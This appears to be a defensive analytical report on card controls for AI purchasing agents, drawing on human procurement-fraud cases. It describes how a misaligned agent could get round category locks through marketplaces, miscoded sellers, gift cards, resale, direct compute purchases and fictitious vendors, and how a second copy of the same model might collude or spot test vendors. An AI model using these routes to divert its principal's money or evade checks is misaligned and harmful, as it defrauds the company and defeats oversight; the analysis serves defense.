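Codes can also become outdated. In another of Visa's examples, a beauty salon opens a spa that eventually earns more than the salon, so the business must change its code or process the spa's sales separately. Visa recommends reviewing codes periodically, but a code could be wrong for months before anyone checks it. Acquirers can also categorize merchants differently under the same international standard, according to *Merchants Category Codes*, a guide from the payment processor Fiserv.

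### An office-supplies card at a marketplace

Suppose a company gives its agent a card with a $1,000 monthly limit and locks it to merchant category codes 5111 (wholesalers of stationery and office supplies) and 5943 (stationery and office-supply stores). The agent needs $240 of printer toner.

The issuer approves the purchase at a store with code 5943. It would also approve a $240 tablet computer from the same store, or gift cards if the store sells them. It declines the purchase at a photocopier wholesaler with code 5044, even if the agent is buying exactly the toner the company wants.

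The agent then finds the toner for $190 on a general marketplace. Visa's code for these marketplaces is 5262, which isn't on the card's list of allowed codes, so the issuer declines this purchase too and the company pays $50 more elsewhere. If this keeps happening, someone will probably add 5262 to the list. The agent can then buy anything on the marketplace, and the lock restricts it only at other sellers.

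Adding the marketplace doesn't change the amount the agent can spend before detection (S), which is still $2,000 if a bookkeeper reads each statement in the middle of the following month. But the agent may get more value from that money. Suppose it is trying to get computer hardware and can pass off 30 percent of its spending, or $600, as legitimate. If the office-supply sellers don't stock the hardware, the agent might have to buy other goods and resell them at half price, leaving it with $300. On the marketplace, it can order the full $600 worth of hardware directly.

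### Marketplaces with one code for every seller

Visa's example of a marketplace is Corriedale's, a fictitious website where several hundred sellers serve sheep farmers. Corriedale's handles the payments, and a customer can buy from several sellers in one transaction. The issuer then receives one request, with one merchant category code, for all of them.

Visa lets a marketplace add the seller's name to its own in the payment data but doesn't require it. Mastercard's *Visa Marketplace Mandate*, a guide for merchants that use Mastercard's payment gateway, tells registered marketplaces not to submit details of their sellers. So the issuer may learn nothing about the final seller even when everyone follows the rules. Architect of the Capitol OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of the Architect of the Capitol's Compliance* (2024) examines purchase cards at the agency that maintains the US Capitol. It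 warns that marketplaces may sell goods from vendors whose merchant codes the bank would otherwise block.

Blocking 5262 may not keep an agent off marketplaces if its card is on another network. Mastercard's *Quick Reference Booklet Merchant Edition* (2024) goes from 5261 (garden supplies) to 5271 (mobile homes), with no marketplace code between them. A company with Mastercard cards would have to find out which code a particular marketplace uses.

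A marketplace has a record of the items in the basket, so it can apply rules that a card issuer can't. A US government program gives government cardholders access to selected online platforms. In March 2024 it added marketplaces such as Amazon Business, which support federal purchasing rules. Similarly, a company could have its agent buy through a business account that the company controls, and could review the items there.

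This works only if the agent uses that account. The US National Archives' Office of Inspector General (NARA OIG) reported that an employee had saved a colleague's purchase-card details in a personal account on an e-commerce site. The purchase the auditors examined appeared legitimate, but the agency didn't control the account that held the order history.

### Payment facilitators and the final seller

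A payment facilitator takes card payments for many smaller sellers. GSA's *Third Party Payment Processors* (2021), a bulletin for federal agencies, gives PayPal and Square as examples of third-party processors and says that these companies own the merchant accounts that accept the card.

Facilitators that follow Visa's rules shouldn't weaken a category lock. The rules require a facilitator to evaluate each seller's business and give it the most appropriate code. The seller's name must also appear in the payment data, alone or after the facilitator's name. A florist that takes payments through a facilitator should therefore have a florist's code, and a card locked to office supplies should be declined there.

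The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the government's rules on charge cards, rates internet payments through third-party platforms as high-risk. In policy quoted by VA OIG, it warns that transaction data "may not be completely passed" to the government's bank. Architect of the Capitol OIG adds that missing data may prevent the bank from blocking a purchase, and that the charge may appear under the processor's name instead of the seller's.

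Visa's rules let some digital wallets charge a card without naming the retailer. If a wallet charges the card for a specific purchase, Visa requires the names of both the wallet operator and the retailer. If the customer adds money to the wallet to spend later, only the operator's name is required. The agent can choose a retailer after the issuer has approved the charge, so a category lock on the card doesn't cover what the agent buys with that money.

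### Third-party payments in two federal agencies

The Department of Veterans Affairs bars its cardholders from using third-party payment companies unless no other vendor is available. The cardholder must then justify the payment in writing and keep documents that identify the actual vendor. The department's inspector general found about 2,000 potentially unauthorized payments of this kind, worth about $2.6 million, in the year to June 2023. They made up 0.03 percent of transactions and 0.05 percent of spending, and the inspector general rated the risk as low.

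The reviewers didn't examine individual payments, so some of the 2,000 may have been properly justified. A search for the names of payment companies would also miss any payment that showed only the seller's name, which Visa allows. The low figure is still fairly good evidence that such payments were rare at an agency that discouraged them.

The Architect of the Capitol had no guidance on third-party processors or vendors, and its cardholders seem to have used them widely. Its OIG sent a survey to 76 cardholders, and 21 of the 36 who completed it had bought through one. This result can't be compared directly with VA's 0.03 percent because it counts people instead of payments. The evaluators also grouped Amazon with PayPal, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents had used a marketplace and how many a payment processor.

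The agency gave each cardholder a set of permitted merchant category codes, and the bank blocked sellers with other codes. But a 2019 evaluation had found that these controls didn't block Amazon or PayPal. The agency relied instead on a yearly review, in which an official picked a sample of purchases by hand and might look more closely at the item descriptions for any from Amazon. An AI agent with a limit of $1,000 a month could spend $12,000 between reviews, and the sample might not include any of its purchases.

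### Exceptions that stay open

A company that keeps its list of codes short will need to make exceptions. The National Archives' standard list for its cardholders includes code 5192, for books, periodicals and newspapers. A cardholder who wants to buy from a seller outside the list, such as a small food store with code 5499, must email the finance office to request the code, or the bank will reject the purchase.

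For the National Archives' inspector general, Sikich tested 24 purchases outside the standard merchant codes. In 19 cases, the finance office hadn't obtained enough information to judge whether the cardholder needed the extra code. The agency had no rules on what a request should contain. Sikich selected high-risk purchases for its tests, so the problem could be less common across all exceptions.

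The exceptions also had no end date. Once the finance office added a code, the cardholder could buy from any merchant with that code until the office removed it, and the agency had no process for reviewing old exceptions. A single $60 order from a food store could therefore leave a card open to all food stores indefinitely.

An agent that shops every day might collect exceptions faster than an employee, and each one leaves an extra merchant code on the agent's card until the company removes it. The company can avoid this by leaving the main card unchanged and issuing a single-use card for each unusual purchase, so the exception ends when the agent uses that card.

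### Sellers with the wrong code

Sellers also get wrong codes by mistake. According to Visa, this can cause declined transactions, inaccurate reports and compliance problems. Visa can require an acquirer to correct a code, but only after somebody notices the error.

A seller in a category that many issuers block may also want the wrong code, because it can make more sales under one they don't block. Visa tries to prevent this by requiring a separate code for certain high-risk lines, such as online drug sales and dating services, even when the merchant's other business is harmless.

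Some evidence suggests that merchants manipulate payment data when they can profit from it. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026) describes a Visa program that has offered lower card fees for purchases with more detailed data. In February 2026, Visa began removing merchants that were "gaming the system". The program concerns purchase details, not category codes, so it shows only that merchants have a motive to supply misleading data and that some have acted on it.

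Visa's manual on merchant codes gives no error rate, and an average rate would be only a rough guide to what an agent could do. If 1 percent of sellers had the wrong code, about 1 percent of an ordinary employee's purchases would be from miscoded sellers. A misaligned agent could seek out miscoded sellers, and a single one with the right goods could be useful to it for months. The agent might have to try several sellers to find one, and the company could watch for the declined purchases.

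A company can estimate the error rate among its own suppliers by checking the category codes of a random 100 against what each supplier mainly sells. If all 100 codes are correct, the true rate is probably below 3 percent. The company would still know little about sellers it has never used, which a misaligned agent might well prefer.

### Allowed and blocked categories

Stripe lets a company either allow only certain merchant categories or block certain categories and allow the rest. Miscoding is a bigger problem when the company uses a blocked list. If it blocks only 7995, the code for betting, a betting site could get around the lock with almost any other code. If it allows only 5111 and 5943, the site would need one of those two codes.

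A blocked list also allows any new code until someone adds it to the list. In April 2025 Visa added 3169 for the airline Riyadh Air, and Marqeta, a card-issuing company, told customers to expect more new Visa codes from April 17, 2026. An agent whose card used a blocked list could have booked with Riyadh Air under the new code, but one whose card allowed only a list of individual airline codes couldn't have until someone added 3169.

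Some card products group codes into broader categories, which can allow more than a company expects. *MCC Mapping for Merchant Category Controls*, a help page from the spend-management company Float, lists couriers and postal services in the same category as stamp and coin stores. A company that allowed this category so an agent could ship parcels would also let it buy from coin dealers.

### Locks to a named merchant

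A lock to one merchant is tighter than a category lock because it excludes other sellers with the same code.

| Lock | What the agent can still buy | Legitimate purchases it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked categories | Anything from sellers with other codes | Useful goods from sellers with blocked codes |
| Allowed categories | Anything from sellers with those codes | Goods from marketplaces and sellers with unexpected codes |
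| One merchant | Anything that merchant sells | Goods from every other seller |

Matching the merchant by name is awkward. Visa allows 25 characters for the name, and a merchant may add a store number, or an order number after an asterisk. A rule that requires an exact match could decline a legitimate order because the order number has changed. A facilitator's name comes before the seller's, so if the company's usual supplier uses a facilitator, a rule that checks only the beginning might also approve the facilitator's other customers.

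Locking a card to a merchant ID avoids the problem of spelling, but one merchant can have several IDs. Visa lets an acquirer assign a separate ID, with its own category code, to each line of business. Locking a card to the ID a shop uses for stationery could stop an agent from buying computers there, and a company might want that restriction. The lock could also block a legitimate order if the shop moved some of its stationery to another ID.

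The main drawback of a lock that excludes all third-party processors and vendors is that it blocks purchases cardholders can't make elsewhere. Nine of the 36 cardholders who answered the Architect of the Capitol OIG survey had used such a seller because the item wasn't available elsewhere, so the lock would have stopped at least one purchase for a quarter of the respondents. Nine also cited a lower price, and six cited faster delivery for urgent needs.

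For a company with regular suppliers, locking an agent's cards to those suppliers may add little work. Suppose an agent places 100 orders a month at $30 each, and 90 go to the same three suppliers. With the lock, a person has to approve the seller for each of the other ten orders, which takes 50 minutes a month at five minutes per order. The lock reduces the amount the agent can spend outside the three suppliers from $3,000 a month to $300, and only at sellers that a person has approved. The benefit is much smaller if one of the three is a general marketplace.

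## Turning permitted purchases into money

A category lock can restrict an agent to office-supply shops. If the agent wants money to spend elsewhere, it first has to convert what it can buy there into something it can spend freely. This conversion loses some of the value, and C in the accounting above is the share that remains. The bookkeeper example assumed that C was 0.5. A large theft at Yale and current resale prices give a better idea of the range.

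### The Yale theft

Jamie Petrone was director of finance and administration for the Department of Emergency Medicine at the Yale School of Medicine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*, she could make and authorize department purchases below $10,000 each. From 2013 or earlier, she used the school's money to order electronics from its vendors, or had her staff order them, and sent them to a business in another state, which resold them and wired money to a company she controlled. In March 2022 she pleaded guilty to wire fraud and filing a false tax return. Yale had lost about $40,504,200.

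The $10,000 threshold worked much like a card's per-purchase limit, although prosecutors describe departmental orders and don't mention a purchase card. Petrone split her purchases to stay below the threshold, so she needed at least 4,051 orders. If the thefts ran from January 2013 to August 2021, that is about nine orders a week and an average loss of $4.7 million a year.

Yale Daily News' *Former School of Medicine administrator sentenced to nine years in prison* reports that she stole almost $25.5 million of the total between fiscal years 2019 and 2022. Yale's fiscal years begin in July, so she was taking about $8 million a year during that period, roughly three times the earlier rate.

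Petrone wrote on internal forms that the equipment was for particular medical studies or other departmental needs. In January 2018 she edited an employee's email so that it seemed to ask her for 50 iPads. *Former Yale administrator defrauded university of more than $40 million* (Alsharif, 2022) reports Petrone's estimate that about 90 percent of her computer-related purchases were fraudulent. The bookkeeper example put L, the share of spending that can pass as legitimate, at 0.3. Petrone's estimate suggests that L can be as high as 0.9 for years in one type of purchase if reviewers read the paperwork but never look for the goods. At 0.9, the agent in the example could divert $1,800 of its $2,000 instead of $600.

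Department officials questioned Petrone in 2020, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2022), but she kept placing orders. EdScoop's *Yale admin stole millions in computer equipment to buy fancy things* (2022) reports that Yale later received an anonymous tip about "suspiciously high volumes of computer equipment", some of which had gone into her own car. Yale's auditors then searched her purchases and emails, and Yale reported her to the authorities on August 25, 2021. According to an FBI affidavit cited by Yale Daily News, she had ordered 8,000 iPads and Surface Pro tablets since January 2021.

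One order for nine tablets looks normal in a hospital department, but 8,000 tablets in eight months does not. Comparing the orders with the equipment in the building would have revealed the gap. VA OIG's *Spot and Report Purchase Card Fraud* (2025) lists goods that never enter the inventory as a warning sign, along with purchases just under the limit and an unexplained rise in spending with one vendor. An inventory check should work well against an agent that diverts hardware, because the hardware will still be missing even if the agent writes a convincing memo.

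### What conversion cost

Petrone received much less than Yale lost. She had spent over $20 million of the proceeds by her sentencing, and she agreed to forfeit another $560,421 from her company's bank account. Together these come to just over half of Yale's loss, so C was at least 0.5. The US Treasury lost about $6.4 million in taxes she didn't pay, which at rates of 30 to 40 percent implies a similar income, very roughly $16 million to $21 million through 2020. C could be higher, because she may have had money that investigators didn't trace.

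Much of the difference probably went to the resellers and their customers as a discount. Petrone also had to get the goods to the reseller, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reports that she shipped them herself. She needed a buyer who would keep taking sealed tablets from a hospital administrator, and she told her customers that Yale gave her access to educational discounts and surplus stock. She also needed a bank account in a company's name.

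Each of these steps left evidence. Police had surveillance footage of her loading boxes into her car, and the bank had records of the wires. But this evidence became useful only after the tip, and for at least seven years before that, it had not limited how much she could take. The judge sentenced her to 109 months in prison and ordered full restitution, according to the IRS's *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (2022).

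### Resale prices for gift cards and electronics

Gift cards are easier to convert to cash than tablets because they weigh almost nothing and have a printed value. The Penny Hoarder's *8 Best Ways to Sell Gift Cards for Cash* says most resell for 60 to 90 percent of face value. NewsNation's *Have a gift card you don’t want?* says a $50 Target card might sell for $42 and a $50 restaurant chain card for $37. When The Krazy Coupon Lady tested a resale site, it was offered $43.25 for a $50 Walmart card.

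Prices in the criminal market are close to these. *Criminal Complaint* (Cutaia, 2025) contains a Homeland Security agent's affidavit against the owners of Wireless World, a Los Angeles electronics exporter, whom the U.S. Department of Justice charged with conspiracy to commit money laundering. The affidavit contains allegations, not court findings. It alleges that theft crews used stolen credit and debit cards to buy gift cards and electronics, which an intermediary then sold to Wireless World. In messages from 2019, suppliers asked for 78.5 to 85 percent of face value for Target cards, about 91 percent for Best Buy cards and 75 percent for Nintendo cards.

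These were stolen bank cards, rather than company-issued cards misused by an employee or agent. Cutaia explains that buyers pay less for fraudulent gift cards because a shop may cancel them once a victim complains. A gift card that an agent bought with its principal's approved card would carry less of this risk, so the lawful resale prices are probably the better guide.

*Used Electronics Resale Data* (Bradley, 2026) gives average sale prices on the resale site Swappa for September 24, 2026. A used iPhone 17 sold for $724 when a new one cost $899, and a used basic iPad sold for $339 when a new one cost $449. Sellers pay a 3 percent fee. A sealed device would probably sell for more. Selling to a dealer is quicker but pays less. SellCell found that dealers' offers for the iPhone 17 range averaged 34.6 percent below retail ten weeks after launch.

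Bulk buyers of suspicious goods pay even less. In the Wireless World messages, a supplier offered 544 vacuum cleaners at $160 each. The buyer replied with a screenshot of the same model at Sam's Club for $299.98, and the supplier lowered his price to $130.

The table applies these rates to $1,000 of purchases.

| Purchase | Source of the rate | Left of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart gift card | The Krazy Coupon Lady, one offer | $865 |
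| Target gift card | NewsNation, typical offer | $840 |
| iPhone 17, sold to a person | Bradley, used, after the fee | $781 |
| Restaurant gift card | NewsNation, typical offer | $740 |
| Basic iPad, sold to a person | Bradley, used, after the fee | $732 |
| iPhone 17 range, sold to a dealer | SellCell, average offer | $654 |
| Electronics in the Yale theft | Yale Daily News, money spent or forfeited | Over $500 |
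| Vacuum cleaners in bulk | Cutaia, last price offered | $433 |

Sales tax reduces the figures for goods a little further. At California's minimum rate of 7.25 percent, $1,000 buys $932 worth of iPhones, and the agent would end up with about $728.

The assumed C of 0.5 was therefore low for an agent that can buy popular gift cards. At 0.865, the patient agent in the bookkeeper example keeps $519 of the $600 it diverts, instead of $300. The agent that spends everything in one afternoon keeps about $779 instead of $450.

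### Why quasi-cash codes miss most gift cards

Card issuers try to prevent conversion by blocking the merchant category codes for things that are nearly money. The main code is 6051, for quasi-cash. Visa requires merchants to code such sales separately, so the issuer can decline a money order and still approve other purchases from the same merchant.

A shop normally sells gift cards under the same merchant category code as its other goods, so a category lock that allows the shop also allows its gift cards. The codes that Ramp blocks for agents don't include grocery, department or electronics stores, and Ramp could hardly add them without making its agent cards useless for ordinary shopping.

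Gift cards also weaken limits on when and how much an agent can spend in total. Suppose an agent uses a card with a $1,000 monthly limit to buy $300 of gift cards each month for a year. It then holds $3,600 in gift cards, which it can spend in a day. If the company freezes the payment card, the agent can still use the gift cards it already has. If the agent wants something the gift cards can buy, it can use their full face value, so C is 1.

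Controls on gift cards work better at the shop or on the receipt, because the shop has a record of what it sold. A company could buy through a business account that excludes gift cards, where a seller offers one, or choose wholesalers that don't stock them. It could also require an itemized receipt for every purchase and have an ordinary script search the receipts for gift cards each evening. The script would find them only after the purchase, but a day's spending is much less than the about six weeks of spending in the bookkeeper example. The receipts should come straight from the seller, because an agent that forwards them could alter one, as Petrone altered the email.

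If these controls work, the agent has to resell goods instead. Selling phones to a dealer reduces its gain by about a quarter compared with Walmart gift cards, and selling vacuum cleaners in bulk reduces it by half. Halving the agent's budget would also halve its gain, whichever route it took.

### Conversion by software and by people

An AI agent could easily handle the paperwork. Petrone had to invent reasons for thousands of orders and needed her staff to place some of them. If its budget allowed, an agent placing one order a minute could place 4,051 in less than three days, each with a plausible explanation. It could also negotiate with buyers, since much of the bargaining in the Wireless World case was done by text message.

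Physical goods are harder to turn into money. An agent can enter a different delivery address, but somebody has to receive the phones, check them and send them on. A person who knows the goods are stolen will want to be paid for the risk. In New Hampshire, the owner of a shipping company took more than $700,000 to divert $2 million of Apple products that he was supposed to forward to Hong Kong, according to MacRumors' *New Hampshire Man Pleads Guilty to Taking Huge Bribe* (2023). That was about 35 percent of the goods' value. If an agent paid that rate and resold iPhones for $781 per $1,000 of value, it would keep $431. A courier who didn't know where the goods came from would charge far less, so 35 percent is closer to the highest rate than the usual one.

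A company can make it harder for an agent to divert goods for resale by fixing the delivery address in its account with each supplier. The card's rules can't restrict where goods are sent, because an ordinary authorization request doesn't include the delivery address.

Gift cards avoid the delivery problem. In one exchange in the affidavit, a supplier sent card numbers, access codes and values in messages. An agent could do the same with cards that a shop delivers by email. It would still need somewhere to receive the money, which may be the main obstacle for software. The resale sites that NewsNation describes pay by bank deposit, PayPal or check, usually within one to five days. Banks and payment companies check their customers' identities, and an agent has no legal identity. It would have to use its principal's account, where the deposits might attract attention, or find a person willing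 to receive the money.

Identity checks aren't a complete barrier either. Wireless World's suppliers received payments through accounts in other people's names. One supplier and his associates used about ten accounts to receive $5.2 million between late 2018 and August 2024. Banks closed many of Wireless World's own accounts over fraud concerns, but the company was still exporting electronics in September 2025.

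Converting purchases into money leaves records that could send an employee to prison, which probably deters many from stealing. A misaligned agent can't go to prison, though it might avoid leaving records if it expected the company to shut it down. Its human helpers do face prosecution, so they are harder to find and charge more. For the company, the records mostly help it discover the diversion and recover some money.

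### When no conversion is necessary

An agent may not need cash. If it wants computing power and one of its permitted suppliers sells that, the agent can buy it directly and C is 1. At the earlier assumed price of three dollars an hour for a rented AI chip, $1,000 buys 333 hours. An agent that first had to turn Walmart gift cards into cash could buy 288 hours, and one that sold vacuum cleaners in bulk could buy 144.

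Direct purchase also avoids most of the other difficulties. The agent needs no delivery address, buyer or bank account, and the charge comes from a supplier the company already uses. An inventory check won't help, because computing time, storage and access to other AI models leave nothing to count.

Ramp's restrictions on metered AI spending and on code 4816 (computer network and information services) could therefore matter more against a misaligned agent than its ban on quasi-cash. A company whose agent only buys office supplies can block sellers of computing with little disruption, and the agent would then have to accept the losses from converting its purchases into money. A software company may need its agent to buy computing every day. It can't tell from the price or the seller which purchases were for its own work, so it has to compare the supplier's usage logs with the jobs it asked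 the agent to run.

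## Fictitious vendors and self-dealing

A company can block sellers of computing and gift cards and still lose money if its agent has an interest in one of the permitted sellers. Fraud examiners call it a billing scheme when someone causes an employer to pay for fictitious goods, inflated invoices or private purchases. A fictitious vendor is a business that exists only to send such invoices. Self-dealing also includes purchases of real goods when the buyer owns the seller or takes money from it.

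### How a false sale passes every limit

Suppose an agent's card works only at stationery stores (code 5943) and allows $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. A human helping the agent runs a shop with that code, charges the card $90 for paper and sends nothing. The issuer sees a permitted code, an amount below $100 and a monthly total below $1,000, as it would if the shop had sent the paper.

The shop sets the price, so it can always stay under the limit. It also writes the receipt, so a reviewer can't treat the receipt as independent evidence of a purchase, as they normally would. The agent doesn't need to resell anything. Assuming card fees of 3 percent and no cut for the helper, C (the share of value left after conversion) is 0.97, compared with 0.865 for a Walmart gift card.

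The agent would need a person to open the fictitious shop's merchant account. Finding that person is the hard part, and they would probably want a share of the money. Restricting the card to named merchants would also stop the scheme, but only if someone other than the agent chooses the merchants.

### The Amazon warehouse case

Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Smyrna, Georgia, from about August 2020 to March 2022, had authority to approve both new vendors and their invoices. According to *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia, she gave details of fake vendors to subordinates, who entered them into Amazon's system without knowing they were fake, and she then approved them. She and her accomplices submitted more than $10 million in invoices for goods and services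 that nobody had provided, and Amazon paid about $9.4 million into bank accounts they controlled.

The subordinates only typed in the vendor details their manager gave them, though the work may have looked properly divided because at least two people handled each record. Wortham typically approved the invoices too, according to *Former Amazon employees plead guilty to $10 million fraud*, an earlier release from the same office.

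Some of the people who might have noticed the fraud took part in it. Demetrius Hines, whose job was to prevent losses at several Amazon sites, supplied stolen personal details for the fake vendors' contacts. A human resources assistant supplied the names of relatives and associates. Prosecutors also allege that an operations manager at another site went on approving fake vendors and invoices after Wortham left. The charges against the manager were still pending in July 2023.

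Wortham pleaded guilty in November 2022. While on bond, she and her partner sent a franchising company forged court papers that purported to show the charges had been dismissed, and the court revoked her bond. A judge later sentenced her to 16 years in prison and ordered her to repay $9,469,731.45. She also forfeited a house, several vehicles and more than $2.7 million from bank accounts.

Amazon paid these invoices by bank transfer, so the case is evidence about vendor approval, not card limits. But with a limit of $3,000 a month, stealing the same amount would have taken about 263 years.

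### Purchase cards at VA hospitals

Several VA employees did use purchase cards. VA OIG describes a supervisor at its Philadelphia medical center who placed more than $1.6 million in card orders with one company and allegedly received more than $28,000 in cash from its owner. He pleaded guilty to accepting gratuities as a public official.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Philly VA supervisor faces probation for accepting more than $28,000* (2023) identifies the supervisor as Garry Salter and ties the cash, some of which came in birthday cards, to $817,904 of purchases between March 2018 and November 2020. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $5,500 fine.

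Salter's orders with the company began in January 2015 and averaged about $23,000 a month, well below the later average for a VA cardholder. So a monthly limit high enough for ordinary work probably wouldn't have stopped him. Neither VA OIG nor the Inquirer reports missing goods, so an inventory check might have found nothing wrong.

His reward was only about 3.4 percent of the purchases tied to it. An agent whose only gain was a kickback at that rate would get $34 from every $1,000 it spent. The principal's loss could be larger if the favored seller charged more than its competitors. But for an agent, this kind of self-dealing has the advantage that the seller already exists and can take cards.

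Ahmed Hassan, a supervisory engineer at the same medical center, kept far more of the money. According to *Longtime VA Contracting Officer Sentenced to Over Five Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, he and his then partner, a social worker, secretly set up a shell company called HT Mechanical. From about 2013 to October 2017, he invented repair jobs, wrote the company's invoices, submitted them under the purchase card program and told VA the work was done. His partner passed the payments back to him by check or in cash. A jury convicted him in 2024, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to 64 months in prison and ordered him to repay $565,058.70.

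A repair, like the computing time an agent might buy, adds nothing to the inventory. Someone who knew the building had to confirm that each job had been done, and at VA that person was Hassan.

Other VA employees found different ways to pay themselves:

| Place | Who received the card payments | What VA received | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | A company that an inventory manager had created and added to the vendor system | Nothing | $2.9 million |
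| Cleveland | A vendor that the cardholder controlled | Medical supplies, at least on paper | About $1.07 million |
| Mountain Home, Tennessee | The PayPal account of the cardholder's wife | Nothing, since he had falsely amended old orders | Over $147,000 |

The Dallas case comes from Chief Healthcare Executive, the Cleveland case from Navy Times and the Mountain Home case from VA OIG. The Mountain Home fraud was the only violation in VA's July 2023 semiannual report on confirmed purchase card misuse. VA has almost 12,000 cardholders, so the single confirmed case may be due more to poor detection than to the rarity of this kind of fraud.

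Requiring a second official's approval doesn't prevent fraud if that official is also taking money. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago VA procurement supervisor sentenced for kickback scandal* reports that Thomas Duncan approved orders from a medical supply company for years, knowing that many of the products would never arrive. The company's president paid him in cash and checks. Duncan received a seven-year sentence.

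### What fraud examiners report

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial survey of its members, covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners in 143 countries and territories. Billing schemes appeared in 508 of them, or 21 percent. The median loss from a billing scheme was $90,000 and the median time to detection was 14 months, which works out at about $6,400 a month.

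Each examiner reported the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. Smaller frauds are therefore underrepresented, which probably raises the median loss. The figures also exclude undetected frauds, many of which have presumably run for longer than 14 months. The 21 percent is a share of frauds, so it doesn't measure how many companies have a billing scheme.

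Even so, 14 months is a better guess for a well-made fictitious vendor than the six weeks or so in the bookkeeper example, because the bookkeeper who reads the statement sees a stationery shop, a plausible price and a matching receipt. If nothing else exposes the shop for 14 months, S (the amount spent before detection) grows from $2,000 to $14,000 on a card with a $1,000 monthly limit. With L, the share that passes as legitimate, still at 0.3 and C at 0.97, the agent gains about $4,070. The card limit still greatly restricts the loss, because it holds the agent's total monthly spending to less than a sixth of the typical billing scheme's monthly loss.

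Tips exposed 43 percent of all the frauds in the study, which included more than billing schemes. Internal audit found 15 percent and management review 13 percent. No other method, including automated transaction monitoring, found more than 5 percent. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. A company that replaces its purchasing staff with agents has fewer employees to notice fraud. Vendors gave another 11 percent of the tips, and honest vendors that lose business to a fictitious one might still complain.

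### Agents that choose and check sellers

Companies can now automate much of this work. Ramp (2026) launched a group of procurement agents on April 29. An employee describes what they need, and one agent asks questions, fills in the request form and looks for breaches of company policy. Others run compliance checks for the security, legal and finance teams before the request reaches an approver. A feature still in early access researches possible vendors, writes the request for proposals, collects and scores the responses, and recommends a winner.

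Ramp already had agents for later steps in purchasing. PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* lists agents for financial controllers from July 2025, agents for accounts payable from October 2025, and bill-payment agents that Ramp and Visa announced in March 2026. A company could therefore use one supplier's agents from finding a vendor to paying its invoice. Ramp doesn't say in its announcement whether these agents run on the same model.

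A person still approves the request but relies heavily on what the agents provide. Ramp estimates that the compliance checks save about two hours of research per request. If a misaligned agent favored one vendor and the checking agent had the same fault, the approver would see a high score and a clean compliance report without having done the research that might have exposed the problem. Wortham's subordinates were in a similar position when they entered vendors their manager had given them.

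### Which duties to separate

The table shows one way to divide the five duties in a purchase when an agent does the buying. It applies the principle of separation of duties to the cases above.

| Duty | What a misaligned agent could do with it | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vendor | Favor a seller it has an interest in | The buying agent, from an approved list |
| Approving the vendor | Add a fictitious seller to the list | A person who checks that the business exists and who owns it |
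| Ordering | Order things that nobody needs | The buying agent, in response to an employee's request |
| Confirming receipt | Vouch for goods that never came | The employee who asked for them |
| Paying | Pay a false invoice | An ordinary program that compares the order, the receipt and the invoice |

The agent can safely choose and order if it has no part in the other three duties. Wortham's fraud depended on her power to approve both vendors and their invoices, and Hassan's on his power to confirm that the work was done. VA OIG lists failure to separate requesting from approving as a warning sign of card fraud, and advises staff to make sure that sellers are legitimate, established businesses.

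Cards make the division harder because an agent that orders online normally pays when it places the order. The company can't withhold the money until the goods arrive, as it could with an invoice. Of the three outside checks, only vendor approval then comes before payment, though the card's limits also apply at that stage.

Confirmation of receipt can still limit later payments. Suppose the company limits an agent to $300 of unconfirmed orders at a time across all sellers and cards, and an employee has to confirm each delivery before the agent can spend that amount again. A fictitious seller could then take $300, after which the agent could not buy anything else until someone explained the missing goods. Without the rule, the agent in the 14-month example diverts $4,200. The limit has to cover all sellers together, since an agent with ten fictitious sellers and a $300 allowance for each could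 take $3,000. The rule also would not limit payments to a seller like Salter's, where the goods may well have arrived.

### Two copies of one model

A company might give the job of approving vendors to a second agent instead of a person. Whether this counts as separation depends on how often the two agents fail together. Let p be the chance that the first agent accepts a fictitious vendor, and q the chance that the second accepts it when the first already has. Then:

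*Chance that the vendor passes both = p × q*

Suppose the first agent accepts 10 percent of fictitious vendors. If the second agent's failures are equally common and unrelated to the first's, it accepts 10 percent of those, and one fictitious vendor in 100 gets through. If the second agent always accepts what the first accepts, one in ten gets through, the same as with no second check.

For two copies of one model, q depends on the cause of the failure. If the first copy accepts a vendor because it misread a registration record, the second may well read the record correctly. If a seller's website contains text designed to mislead an agent, it won't mislead a second copy that never visits the site. Separate logins also help against a thief who steals one of them. But if training has given the model an aim that its principal wouldn't accept, both copies have that aim. They might not need to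 exchange messages, because the second copy could recognize a vendor that serves it.

A company that wants to limit a misaligned agent should treat two copies of one model as one agent holding both duties. A model from another developer would be more independent, but developers train their models on similar data and in similar ways, so q could still be well above 10 percent.

A company can estimate q, the chance that the second copy accepts a fake vendor the first copy accepted, by adding invented vendors to the list of applicants. If the first copy accepts 20 of 200 invented vendors and the second accepts 15 of those 20, q is about 75 percent, and the second check catches only a quarter of the fake vendors that the first copy missed. This test measures honest mistakes better than misalignment, because a misaligned agent that recognized the test could reject every invented vendor and still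 accept a fake vendor of its own.

### The case for software

Supporters of automated purchasing can fairly reply that human purchasing often works badly. Ramp claims that 98 percent of US businesses have no dedicated procurement team, so for most of them the alternative to an agent is a busy finance manager with no one to share the duties. ACFE found billing schemes in 28 percent of fraud cases at organizations with fewer than 100 employees and 18 percent at larger ones.

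Large organizations can have difficulty reviewing every card purchase. VA OIG found 14 officials who each oversaw more than the permitted 40 card accounts for prosthetics. Together, those accounts had about 326,400 transactions in a year, or roughly 93 per official every working day. Software could examine all of them, compare each price with what other buyers paid, and keep a record from the first request to the final payment. A program with fixed rules also can't take a cash bribe. Ramp's price benchmarks might be particularly useful against a seller that raises its prices to recover the kickbacks it pays.

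ACFE's figures give this view some support. Organizations that actively monitored their data had a median loss of $70,000 and caught frauds after a median of 9 months, compared with $150,000 and 16 months for those that didn't. Monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because organizations that monitor their data probably have other good controls too.

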